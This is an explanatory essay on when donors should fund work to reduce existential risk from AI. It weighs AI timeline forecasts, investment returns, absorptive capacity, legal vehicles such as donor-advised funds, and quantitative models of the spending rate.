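# When to fund work on existential risk from AI, and how to plan for the donors still to come

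## The decision about when to give

AI safety is research, policy work and field-building (mostly recruiting and training people) that aims to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The worst such risk is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Donations pay for much of the work done outside AI companies and governments, and donors must decide when to give as well as what to support. Timing is harder here than in most charity because nobody knows how soon the most dangerous systems will arrive and other donors' money is growing fast.

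A donor with $200,000 for AI safety can give it all this year, give $40,000 a year for five years, or invest it and give the proceeds later. Convergence Analysis, a research group that mapped the question for people concerned with the long-term future, points out that "later" can mean anything from months to millennia, and that in each period a donor can give nothing, everything or any fraction. The spending rate is the fraction of capital a donor gives away in a year; for the three plans above, it starts at 100%, 20% and zero. Front-loading means giving more now than one's usual yearly amount because one expects a later dollar to achieve less.

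Most early donors to AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Two of its founders, the philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give away much of their income over their careers, and more than 10,000 people have since joined, as Ord recounts in *Broad Timelines*. People in the movement debated whether to give now or later well before anyone got rich from AI, and many of the terms below come from them.

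### Marginal value

The marginal value of a donation is the good that one more dollar does, given what people already spend. It usually falls as donors spend more on the same work in the same period, because they tend to fund the best projects first. Economists call this diminishing returns.

Suppose the projects ready for funding in one year could use $200 million. The best $50 million of projects yield 3 units of good per $100,000, the next $50 million yield 2 units, and the last $100 million yield 1. If other donors spend $40 million that year, a donor's $200,000 gift adds 6 units. If they spend $150 million, the same gift adds 2. So if the others spend $40 million this year and $150 million next year, a donor who waits a year must triple the money in that time to do as much good as a gift today. If other donors' spending fell instead, waiting would do more good even with no investment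 return.

This example assumes a fixed list of projects. New organisations and ideas lengthen the list, so the marginal value of funding need not fall as spending rises. Much of the disagreement about timing is about how fast the number of good projects will grow compared with the money available to fund them.

When to give also depends on the size of the gift. A fund with $50 million could finance everything in the top group in one year, which is a reason to spread its giving over time. The donor's $200,000 is 0.4% of that group and barely changes the marginal value of funding in the field, so diminishing returns give little reason to spread it. However, $200,000 can greatly change the marginal value of funding within a single two-person project. Uncertainty about the future and the chance to learn from the first grants are better reasons for a small donor to spread gifts.

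### Reasons to wait and reasons to give now

Investment returns are the most familiar reason to wait. At 7% a year, money doubles in about ten years. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast episode, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argued that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect far higher returns, of 10 to 100 times, because market prices do not yet reflect what AI will do. They argued that philanthropists should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. AI workers could then replace scarce human staff, so hiring would no longer limit how fast organisations grow. They also acknowledged that scaling philanthropy well may depend on slow real-world learning that AI labour cannot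 speed up. They consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, so the donor with $200,000 should give it little weight.

The other main reason to wait is to learn more. Convergence Analysis, following the researcher Sjir Hoeijmakers, distinguishes exogenous from endogenous learning. Exogenous learning comes from the rest of the world, as when scientists publish results or other people test new projects. It favours delay because a donor gets it just by waiting. Endogenous learning doesn't favour delay, because it comes from the donor's own grants and research, and a donor who only waits never gets it.

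But artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, might arrive early, which favors giving sooner. A later gift cannot prevent a catastrophe that has already happened or shape a law that legislators have already passed. If donors see a 20% chance that AGI will arrive before they give away the invested money, and think the money would then be useless, the investment must grow by 25% to match a gift today. MacAskill and Davidson reject the premise that money becomes useless once AGI arrives, and argue that philanthropists should not treat AGI as a hard deadline.

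Early funding can also give new organisations time to grow. They need years to find their purpose, train people and earn the trust of policymakers, so a gift that starts one now may produce a much larger organisation later. Giving What We Can grew this way for 17 years. This reason is in tension with the previous one, since an organisation that needs five years to mature contributes little if AGI arrives in two. A donor who cites both reasons should say which projects each one supports.

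Many people also expect rich donors to arrive later, above all the founders and staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, bases a reply to MacAskill on this expectation, and assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to the donor's share of all philanthropic funding in the year of the gift. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until the billion has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, because it is in AI shares as well. The donor's $10 billion will then be about 1% of a yearly total of about $1 trillion.

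The sums in *Contra MacAskill on saving money* are illustrative, and the trillion is far more than donors have pledged. Its useful point is that the investment return cancels out when everyone holds the same shares. A high return increases the donor's gift and the competition for good projects by the same factor, leaving only the growth in the number of donors. The argument fails to the extent that new donors give to other causes, give slowly, or find many new projects worth funding. The two positions differ widely in practice. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N put the figure at 30–50%.

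Two smaller considerations also affect when to give. Donors sometimes lose interest in a cause or change their values while they wait, which favours giving now or making a binding commitment to give later. But some opportunities do not exist yet, which is a reason to keep some money back.

### AI timelines in late 2026

A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they assign to when AGI or a comparable level of AI will arrive. Forecasts differ partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

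The shortest prominent AI timelines shortened again in November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Relying mainly on this evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of an automated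 AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Crowd forecasts on the platform Metaculus fall in the middle. In a snapshot from the second half of 2026, their median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median had been 2033 in February.

Several serious forecasters still think transformative AI is more than a decade away. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that his median was 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts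 from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, said 2047. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour.

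The camps disagree partly about how much AI's measured progress proves. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Erdil doubts that benchmark scores track progress towards human-level AI, so a fast rise in scores does little to change his view. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) made a related objection to the November forecasts in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR measured how far AI speeds up AI research, but its estimate doesn't address the main doubt of people with long timelines. They mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that excels at everything, because that step may need data from the outside world that is slow to collect.

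Recent evidence counts against the slow forecasts, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also answered before METR published its estimate. Neither fact settles what happens after AI research is automated, and most of the delay in the long forecasts falls in that period.

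A donor can act without choosing between short and long timelines. The middle 80% of Ord's distribution for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100, which leaves a one in ten chance that it arrives within three years, even with a median of 2038. He recommends that different people specialise in short and long horizons, so that the field as a whole covers both. Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Most donors with $200,000 will find it easier to avoid both problems with two or three gifts than with one.

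### Legal vehicles

The legal form of a gift can determine how the money can be used later. The ordinary US charity is a 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code. US donors can deduct gifts to it from their taxable income, but the law limits how much it can lobby. A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, reports that most AI safety funding is tax-deductible, which leaves political work short of funds.

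The flexibility of a 501(c)(4) costs the donor the tax deduction. If the deduction saves 35 cents on the dollar, a donor can give $200,000 to a 501(c)(3) or $130,000 to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group for the same after-tax cost of $130,000. The lobbying group therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

A donor-advised fund is a US charitable account that gives the donor a tax deduction at once and pays out to charities later. The money can grow in the account for years, which appears to suit a donor who wants to wait, but the donor cannot take it back or send it to a political candidate. In the discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one commenter regretted having put money into such a fund, because the best opportunities now seemed to lie outside 501(c)(3) organisations. Another participant replied that a person who had tried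 to donate a year earlier, instead of postponing the choice, might have discovered the political opportunities then. Both readings are plausible. The first concerns keeping options open, while the second describes a missed chance for endogenous learning, which is what donors learn through their own efforts to give.

*We need unhobbled donors* puts the cap on direct contributions to an election campaign at $7,000 per donor, so a donor would have to split $200,000 among at least 29 campaigns. These gifts also have deadlines. Money still in a donor-advised fund, or in shares the owner could not sell, was no use to a candidate in the November 2026 midterms.

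### The order of the steps

Some of these choices depend on others, which suggests an order:

1. Choose the kinds of work to support, and find out which of them need money early.
2. Set a provisional spending rate from one's own AI timelines and expected investment return, with the help of a spending model if the sum is large.
3. Find out who already funds the work, and estimate how much more money will come and when.
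4. Adjust the gift for those other donors, including for crowding out, where one donor's gift causes another to give less to the same project.
5. Decide whether to sell any AI company shares, if the money is in them.
6. Check how a small project would fare once larger funders arrive, before relying on it to last or to grow.
7. Choose the legal vehicle.

Choosing the vehicle for the money comes last because it is the hardest choice to reverse. Donors often have to make it earlier because the tax year is ending. They can then put only the money that will certainly go to charities into a donor-advised fund and keep the rest outside it.

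## Which kinds of AI safety work gain most from early money

Early money helps most with training people, starting organisations, earning legislators' trust and working out what the field should do next, because the benefits of this work accumulate. It also matters for research that prepares for AGI within a few years, because nobody can fund that research afterwards. It helps least with detailed research on AI systems that nobody has designed yet. The main arguments for this ranking date from 2014 and 2015, when the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, so some of their numbers need updating.

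### Five effects of timing

Ord's July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* describes five effects that make the same work more or less valuable depending on when people do it. Donations to AI safety mostly pay salaries, so nearly all of his reasoning about labour also applies to money.

Nearsightedness favours waiting, because people don't know what form distant threats will take or what would help against them. Ord imagined a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, then finds that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. She would have achieved more by working later, with better information.

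The other four effects favour an early start. Course setting means finding out whether the field is heading in the wrong direction, and correcting it if so. For example, a donor might fund a study of whether AI safety needs more researchers or more managers. If the answer changes whom training programmes recruit, it is more useful before they have trained thousands of people than after.

Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, provided the gain takes little effort to maintain. A policy analyst who learns how developers train AI models can use that knowledge in every later year. Ord also counted better management, political influence and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement.

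Growth means using work now to get more work later, as when a mentoring programme trains researchers who go on to mentor others. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected this growth to level off once a movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest, and warned that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

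Ord also counted financial investment as growth. Unlike a worker's hours, a donor's money can be saved for later, so growth favours giving now only if the people and organisations that a gift supports will multiply faster than the donor's investments. That test is easy to pass at the real return of a few per cent that Ord had in mind, but hard for a donor who expects AI shares to rise tenfold.

Serial depth is the number of steps that people must finish one after another. Before a government can require a test for deception in AI models, researchers must invent the test, check it on larger models and agree on a standard. Doubling the budget won't halve the time these steps take. Ord was least sure of this effect, and the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

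He roughly estimated that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could have ten times its later value. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 2.5 times as large in five. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, since researchers can experiment on models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. Shorter timelines and reduced nearsightedness both make direct research a stronger candidate for early money than it was in 2014.

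Even then, Ord made exceptions for some early research, which can show whether a risk is credible, attract academics to the subject, and give a movement something concrete to raise money for.

### Two models of early and late AGI

Ord suggested that quantitative models might help, and Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, presented two in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). They compare preparing for AGI within 20 years ("soon") with preparing for AGI 20 to 70 years away ("later"). Both kinds of work happen now, so the models address which scenario to prepare for rather than when to give. They are still relevant to timing, because future donors can help prepare for late AGI, but only today's donors can prepare for early AGI.

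Both models assume that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the resources spent. Suppose that solving a problem takes a total of D dollars, and nobody knows D to within a factor of thousands. One way to express that ignorance is to treat every order of magnitude between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b* as equally likely. The chance that total spending of *x* is enough is then

P(x) = ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

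and the gain from one more dollar is the slope of that curve:

P′(x) = 1 ÷ (x × ln(b/a))

Since ln(b/a) is constant, the gain is proportional to 1/x. If D lies between $10 million and $100 billion, each tenfold rise in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra $1 million adds about 0.11 points when total spending is $100 million, and about 0.011 points when it is $1 billion.

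The direct-value model assumes that extra work now has no effect on how much work other people do. Writing S for soon and L for later, the value of work on early AGI relative to work on late AGI is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

- p is the probability of facing each problem. Eight estimates from FHI researchers had a median ratio of 0.22, which makes early AGI about a fifth as likely as late AGI.
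- n is the relevance of present work. The median ratio was 1.5 in favour of early AGI, because people can see better what would help. This is where nearsightedness enters the model.
- r is the total of resources that will go into each problem before people need the solution. The ratio is upside down because of the 1/x rule. The median was 10, meaning that late AGI would get ten times as much.

Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on early AGI does about three times as much good.

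The growth model takes the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If someone raises the total work ever done on a problem by 1% today, the total will still be 1% higher when AGI arrives. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% rise adds the same amount to the chance of success however large the total has become, so the arrival date drops out. What matters is the percentage that one unit of work adds now, and that is larger for the problem with less past work, *h*:

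v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

By the median estimate, late AGI had already received three times as much work as early AGI. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late AGI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AGI.

Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to early AGI. A donor can also read the two results as applying to different kinds of work, so that research that draws in nobody else should be aimed at early AGI, while field-building has more reason to be aimed at late AGI.

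The inputs are so uncertain that the direct-value model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every ratio and 153 with the highest. The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If the gain from an extra dollar fell with the square root of total resources, the tenfold gap in resources would contribute a factor of only 3.2 instead of 10, and the direct-value result would drop from 3.3 to about 1.

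AGI forecasts have changed a lot since 2015, so the table recalculates both models with the end of 2030 as the boundary between soon and later. The probabilities are illustrative. They roughly match views forecasters held in 2026 and leave out the chance that AGI never arrives. The other ratios keep their 2015 medians. Results above 1 favour work on early AGI.

| Illustrative view | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI later | Direct-value model | Growth model |
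|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 60% | 40% | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Even odds | 50% | 50% | 15 | 3 |
| Broad timelines | 20% | 80% | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Long timelines | 5% | 95% | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The broad view resembles that of Ord, who now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. FHI researchers once gave about the same odds for a twenty-year window, so the broad view's results are close to those of 2015.

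The old resource figures are probably the least reliable part of this exercise. The largest AI safety funder was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). If such spending continues, even early AGI will arrive after donors have spent billions preparing for it. If late AGI would get only three times the total resources of early AGI, instead of ten, the direct-value result falls from 3.8 to 1.1 for broad timelines and from 22.5 to 6.8 for short timelines. A donor who expects short timelines should therefore still aim mainly at early AGI.

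The ratio of past work may even have reversed. Ord suspects that people in AI safety now focus on early AGI, perhaps too much. If early AGI has received twice as much work as late AGI, the growth model's result for broad timelines drops from 0.75 to 0.13, which makes field-building for late AGI about eight times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt also left out how good the future would be if people avoid an AI takeover. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two researchers' estimates that this future would be 29% and 54% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a fast transition in 2027 carries more risk of a handful of people seizing power. Adjusting for this difference would reverse a 1.1 to 1 preference for early AGI, but not a 3.8 to 1 preference. The researchers said they could easily have given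 a different ranking on another day.

Their advice to funders depends more on how fast anyone can spend money well. They think researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on early AGI, but funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because it is hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. This limit hardly affects a donor with $200,000, who could pay one researcher's salary next month. It is a serious problem for the field as a whole, and some funders want to use early money to solve it.

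### Early money and absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a project or field can use well within a given time. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) judged that the world has orders of magnitude too few great organisations to absorb the AI wealth about to reach philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It considers money that organisations receive today worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire, plan and expand. EA Funds, which makes grants with money from donors of all sizes, argued similarly when it launched a fund for early-stage projects in August 2026. It cited Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field grows large enough in time.

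Suppose a new organisation can double its budget every year without wasting money. If it starts with $1 million in 2027, it can use $8 million in 2030, but if it starts with the same amount in 2029, it can use only $2 million in 2030. A donor who pays for the earlier start therefore lets the organisation use $6 million more of other people's money that year, which is valuable if money is plentiful by then and good projects are scarce.

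The example assumes that the organisation needs those early years, but recent grants give mixed evidence for this. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Both groups already had a track record. But Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. So a new organisation can sometimes start large if a large funder trusts its founder. It is too early to tell whether any of this money will be well spent, because the grantees will spend it over several years.

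Shortages of people complicate the argument further. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, but very few advisers can vet projects for them. Junior researchers are much less scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, and many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Funding another fellowship place does little to help the field absorb more money if nobody has time to supervise the graduate. Paying someone who will found or manage an organisation probably helps more.

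EA Funds argues that money affects how many people try to start something. An aspiring founder usually has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. The history of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, fits this account. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, began doing AI safety research on the side in 2022 with a personal grant. In early 2023 he joined the mentoring programme MATS, where he found his first colleagues, and then started Apollo. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS.

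His account appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker who acknowledges choosing the testimonials. The post also reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of these, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation funded by the grantmaker's team among the top four influences on their careers. University groups were the most common, listed by 25%. The survey probably overstates the effect, because the funder ran it and found some respondents through the programmes. The survey is better evidence that early programmes changed careers than that they produced good work.

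Another risk is that the later money never comes. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion from July 2026, the political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that wealthy people have tended to give away about 1% to 1.5% a year, far below the 10% that Ransohoff assumed. An organisation that expanded for donors who never appear would have to lay off staff. The case for building absorptive capacity is therefore strongest for small first grants that would be worth making anyway, and weaker for enlarging an organisation that already has enough money for its next two years.

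### Project Tailwind

The most direct attempt to create new organisations is Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, which opened on 9 September 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). In *Project Tailwind*, its page for applicants, Coefficient Giving compares AI with aviation and medicine, which have incident investigators, trial regulators and other safety institutions that AI lacked until recently. The funder describes talent as the bottleneck, so besides offering grants, it is paying bounties for referrals of successful founders and sending out talent scouts.

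Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

- Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million pay founders to develop an idea, build a team and test their approach over 9 to 18 months. Founders don't need a legal entity yet.
- Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million pay for launching and scaling an organisation over 18 to 36 months.
- Scale grants of $20 million to $200 million or more go to new organisations with exceptional founders, or to existing ones with a strong record.

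Founders need a convincing account of how their work would reduce catastrophic risk, and must be able to work without clear feedback, since it is hard to measure whether they prevented a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving also advises them to talk to existing groups first, because some ideas work better as a new team inside one of them. Its *Build something important* introduces a list of initiatives, each of which a grantmaker wants to fund, but founders may propose others.

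Judging roughly by the grant periods, such organisations may not be ready in time if timelines are short. A founder who started in September 2026 and used the whole pre-seed and seed periods would take between 27 and 54 months, finishing between December 2028 and March 2031. On the shortest timelines, AI will be able to replace the best human researchers well before then. Coefficient Giving has partly allowed for this by letting founders apply for more money as soon as three months after a pre-seed grant. With its encouragement, existing organisations are also becoming more ambitious, with larger budgets for computing power and higher salaries. If timelines are short, expanding an existing organisation is a safer bet than starting a new one, because the team is already in place.

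A donor with $200,000 could match the smallest Tailwind grant or make eight first grants of $25,000, a size that EA Funds says many institutional funders don't offer.

### Policy work

Advocates can draft a bill in weeks, but earning legislators' trust takes much longer. They also don't control when legislators will want to act, which may be after an accident or an election. So they have to build relationships before they know which bill they will propose.

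Suppose one opportunity to pass an important AI law will come in the next five years, with equal probability in each year. Suppose also that a policy group needs two years to become a trusted adviser. A group that starts now will be ready for the last three of those years, so it has a 60% chance of being ready when the opportunity comes. If donors wait a year to fund it, the chance falls to 40%. If they wait until the opportunity comes, the group won't be ready, however much they spend.

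Uncertainty about AI timelines makes waiting worse. Ord argues that governments will probably not learn when transformative AI is coming until it is upon them, when it will be too late for anything except knee-jerk measures. New expertise also takes years to spread. Ord recalls not knowing what "AI governance" meant when Allan Dafoe first told him about it ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

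Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for political influence than for research. In his 2014 essay, Ord classed influence with money as a general-purpose resource, because people can direct it to whatever turns out to matter. A senator's adviser who trusts a policy group on chip exports may later listen to it on liability law.

But political relationships count less clearly as lasting self-improvement, because they need upkeep as elections remove officials and staff change jobs. Using probabilities published by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, Ord calculated a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% after that. On those figures, ties to the present administration are most useful in little more than a quarter of cases. Relationships with career officials and with legislators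 from both parties should last longer.

Policy work also varies in how early it needs funding. Forethought considers support for candidates in state or junior national offices more valuable if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates need time to reach more powerful positions. On short timelines, money does more good when it supports people who already know the legislators in charge, or detailed plans that a government could adopt at once.

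### The danger of funding the wrong work

The main objection to early money is that donors often spend it on the wrong thing. Ord estimates that early research may be worth less than a tenth as much as later research. If research today has a fraction *f* of the value that the same research would have in five years, and later research is useless once AGI has arrived, then funding it today is better only if the chance of AGI within five years exceeds 1 − *f*. That chance must exceed 90% if *f* is one tenth, but only 40% if *f* is 60%. Someone with short timelines would put the chance above 40%, but Ord would not. This calculation leaves out diminishing returns, which favour early research if few people are doing it.

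Research tied to a particular AI design is the riskiest to fund early. Ord notes that nine years ago, neither large language models nor the transformers they run on existed. Someone who had worked out a detailed safety plan for the systems of that time would have had to start again. Work that depends on today's leading companies or politicians runs a similar risk if AGI is ten years away. Training in general skills and unrestricted support for good researchers are safer, because people can change projects.

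The objection also applies to growth, which multiplies mistakes along with everything else. If a field recruits a thousand people to an unpromising research programme, they will have reasons to defend it. Course setting should therefore come before a field expands, and a funder in a hurry should pay for some criticism of its own plans.

A newer problem for recruitment is that many beginners may always lag behind AI systems in research ability. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter estimated that this will be true of perhaps half of the people who seriously start on AI safety in the next year, and would therefore already spend less on attracting beginners. Others replied that most of the impact of people in AI safety comes from policy, communication and helping people understand the risk, and that new recruits often do useful work within a year.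 These replies are a good defence of training people for policy or management, but a much weaker defence of a three-year programme that trains only junior researchers.

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends research that humans will not have time to finish. AI systems could later take over an incomplete research programme, and without one, people would have to rely more on those systems' judgement about what to study. This gives donors more reason to fund the early, exploratory part of a long project, in which people define the problem and explain why it matters, than to pay for years of routine work that AI systems may soon do cheaply. The argument fails if those systems are too untrustworthy to do safety research, which is one of the dangers the research is meant to address.

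### A portfolio for uncertain timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends a portfolio that includes both a hedge against early AI and projects that need five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field, building a community, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so with a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord had previously thought there was no time left to write another.

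Someone who puts the chance of AGI within five years at 50% should require a five-year project to be twice as good as an immediate one. Ord thinks that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a long project can meet that requirement. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time after adjusting for AI timelines. His adjustment also accounts for direct work being more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

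Some funders already divide their effort in this way. Coefficient Giving launched a team in 2025 to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams work by theme and hedge across timelines. Ord thinks the world does too little to prepare for AI arriving early, but that the people who care most about AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. A donor adding to that group's spending should therefore look first for good long-term projects, unless they expect transformative AI clearly sooner than Ord does.

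One commenter on Ord's essay disagreed, arguing that work for short timelines usually remains useful if AGI takes longer, while work for long timelines helps less if AGI comes soon. Forethought accepts part of this, since research for early AGI trains people who can later study other problems, but says that donors would lose something by postponing all long-term work. A safety community in China, for example, would take many years to build, and would matter most if AGI arrived late enough for China to have taken the lead. A donor could act on much of both views by funding urgent research at an organisation that also trains new staff, and separately funding a project that needs at least five years to succeed.

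## Calculating how fast a fund should spend

Published advice on what share of its capital a fund should give away each year ranges from zero to about 35%. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how soon AGI will arrive and whether money will still be useful afterwards.

### The case for patience

Patient philanthropy means investing money for decades or centuries before giving it away. The economist Philip Trammell developed the idea at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 in shares that return 5% a year, which grow to more than $125,000 after a century and about $17 million after two.

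This growth most helps funders with a low discount rate, the percentage by which someone values a benefit less for each year of delay. A patient funder cares as much about people in 2126 as about people today, and discounts only for the risk that the money will be lost or that nobody will be left to benefit.

*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gives a formula for the share of capital to spend each year, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928:

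share = (rθ − r + δ) ÷ θ

Here r is the investment return, δ is the discount rate, and θ measures how quickly marginal value falls as spending rises. If θ is 1 (logarithmic returns), the share equals δ whatever the investment return, so a funder with a 1% discount rate spends 1% a year. With a 5% return, the same funder spends 2.3% a year if θ is 1.5 and nothing if θ is 0.8.

Other donors can make patience even more attractive. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studied donors who support the same work but have different discount rates. In the simplest cases, the patient donors spend nothing early and the impatient donors spend nothing later. Impatient donors have already paid for the best current projects, so a patient donor does more good by saving for the years after the impatient donors' money runs out. Patient donors gain most from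 waiting when they hold a small share of the total funds. An earlier abstract of the paper reports that, in a variety of circumstances, patient funders invest everything they have for long periods.

Even a patient funder should spend when a brief, exceptionally valuable opportunity appears, and many people in AI safety think the years before AGI are such an opportunity. But early estimates of the right spending rate were low. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) cites figures of just over 1% a year from Todd in 2021 and MacAskill in 2022.

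The argument for patience is also weaker for existential risk than for poverty. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* leaves open whether the argument applies to existential risk, because nobody has a simple model or good data on how the cost of reducing risk changes over time. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* disputes the argument even for poverty. If donors gave $10 billion to poor people today, the recipients could invest it at 7% and have $8.68 trillion in a century, so they don't need a foundation to invest for them. This objection only partly applies to AI safety. A research group can save a grant, but it can't easily pass the money to a better group founded in 2030.

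In 2020, Michael Dickens, who has published several models of when to give, compared giving now with giving in a century. He assumed that each halving of existential risk costs the same amount. On that assumption, giving now is better only if the yearly chance of extinction exceeds the investment return. The estimates he collected averaged 0.23% a year and none was above 0.71%, so waiting was clearly better under his assumption.

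The result changed when he added future spending by other people. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year, the donor has $1 billion, and halving the risk costs $10 million. If nobody else spends anything, waiting is better at any return above 0.2%. If the rest of the world will spend $100 billion on the problem in a century, waiting is better only if the investment returns more than 3.2% a year. If it will spend $10 trillion, the threshold rises to 8%. Expecting rich donors later can therefore make spending now better than waiting, even without short AI timelines.

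### Adding an uncertain AGI date

In his 2020 comparison, Dickens treated the danger as the same every year. In 2021 he built a model in which most of it comes at one moment, when AGI arrives. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety and decides once a decade how much to spend on research, investing the rest. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Both follow log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of late dates and large amounts. If the research is insufficient when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder gets a benefit equal to the logarithm of its remaining money.

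With a median AGI date around 2050, the best plan is to spend almost nothing while AGI is very unlikely, then about 3% of capital a year in the few decades around the median. Spending falls again if the median passes without AGI. If the median is 100 years away, the fund spends nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If the median is ten years away, the fund spends 5% a year for the first decade.

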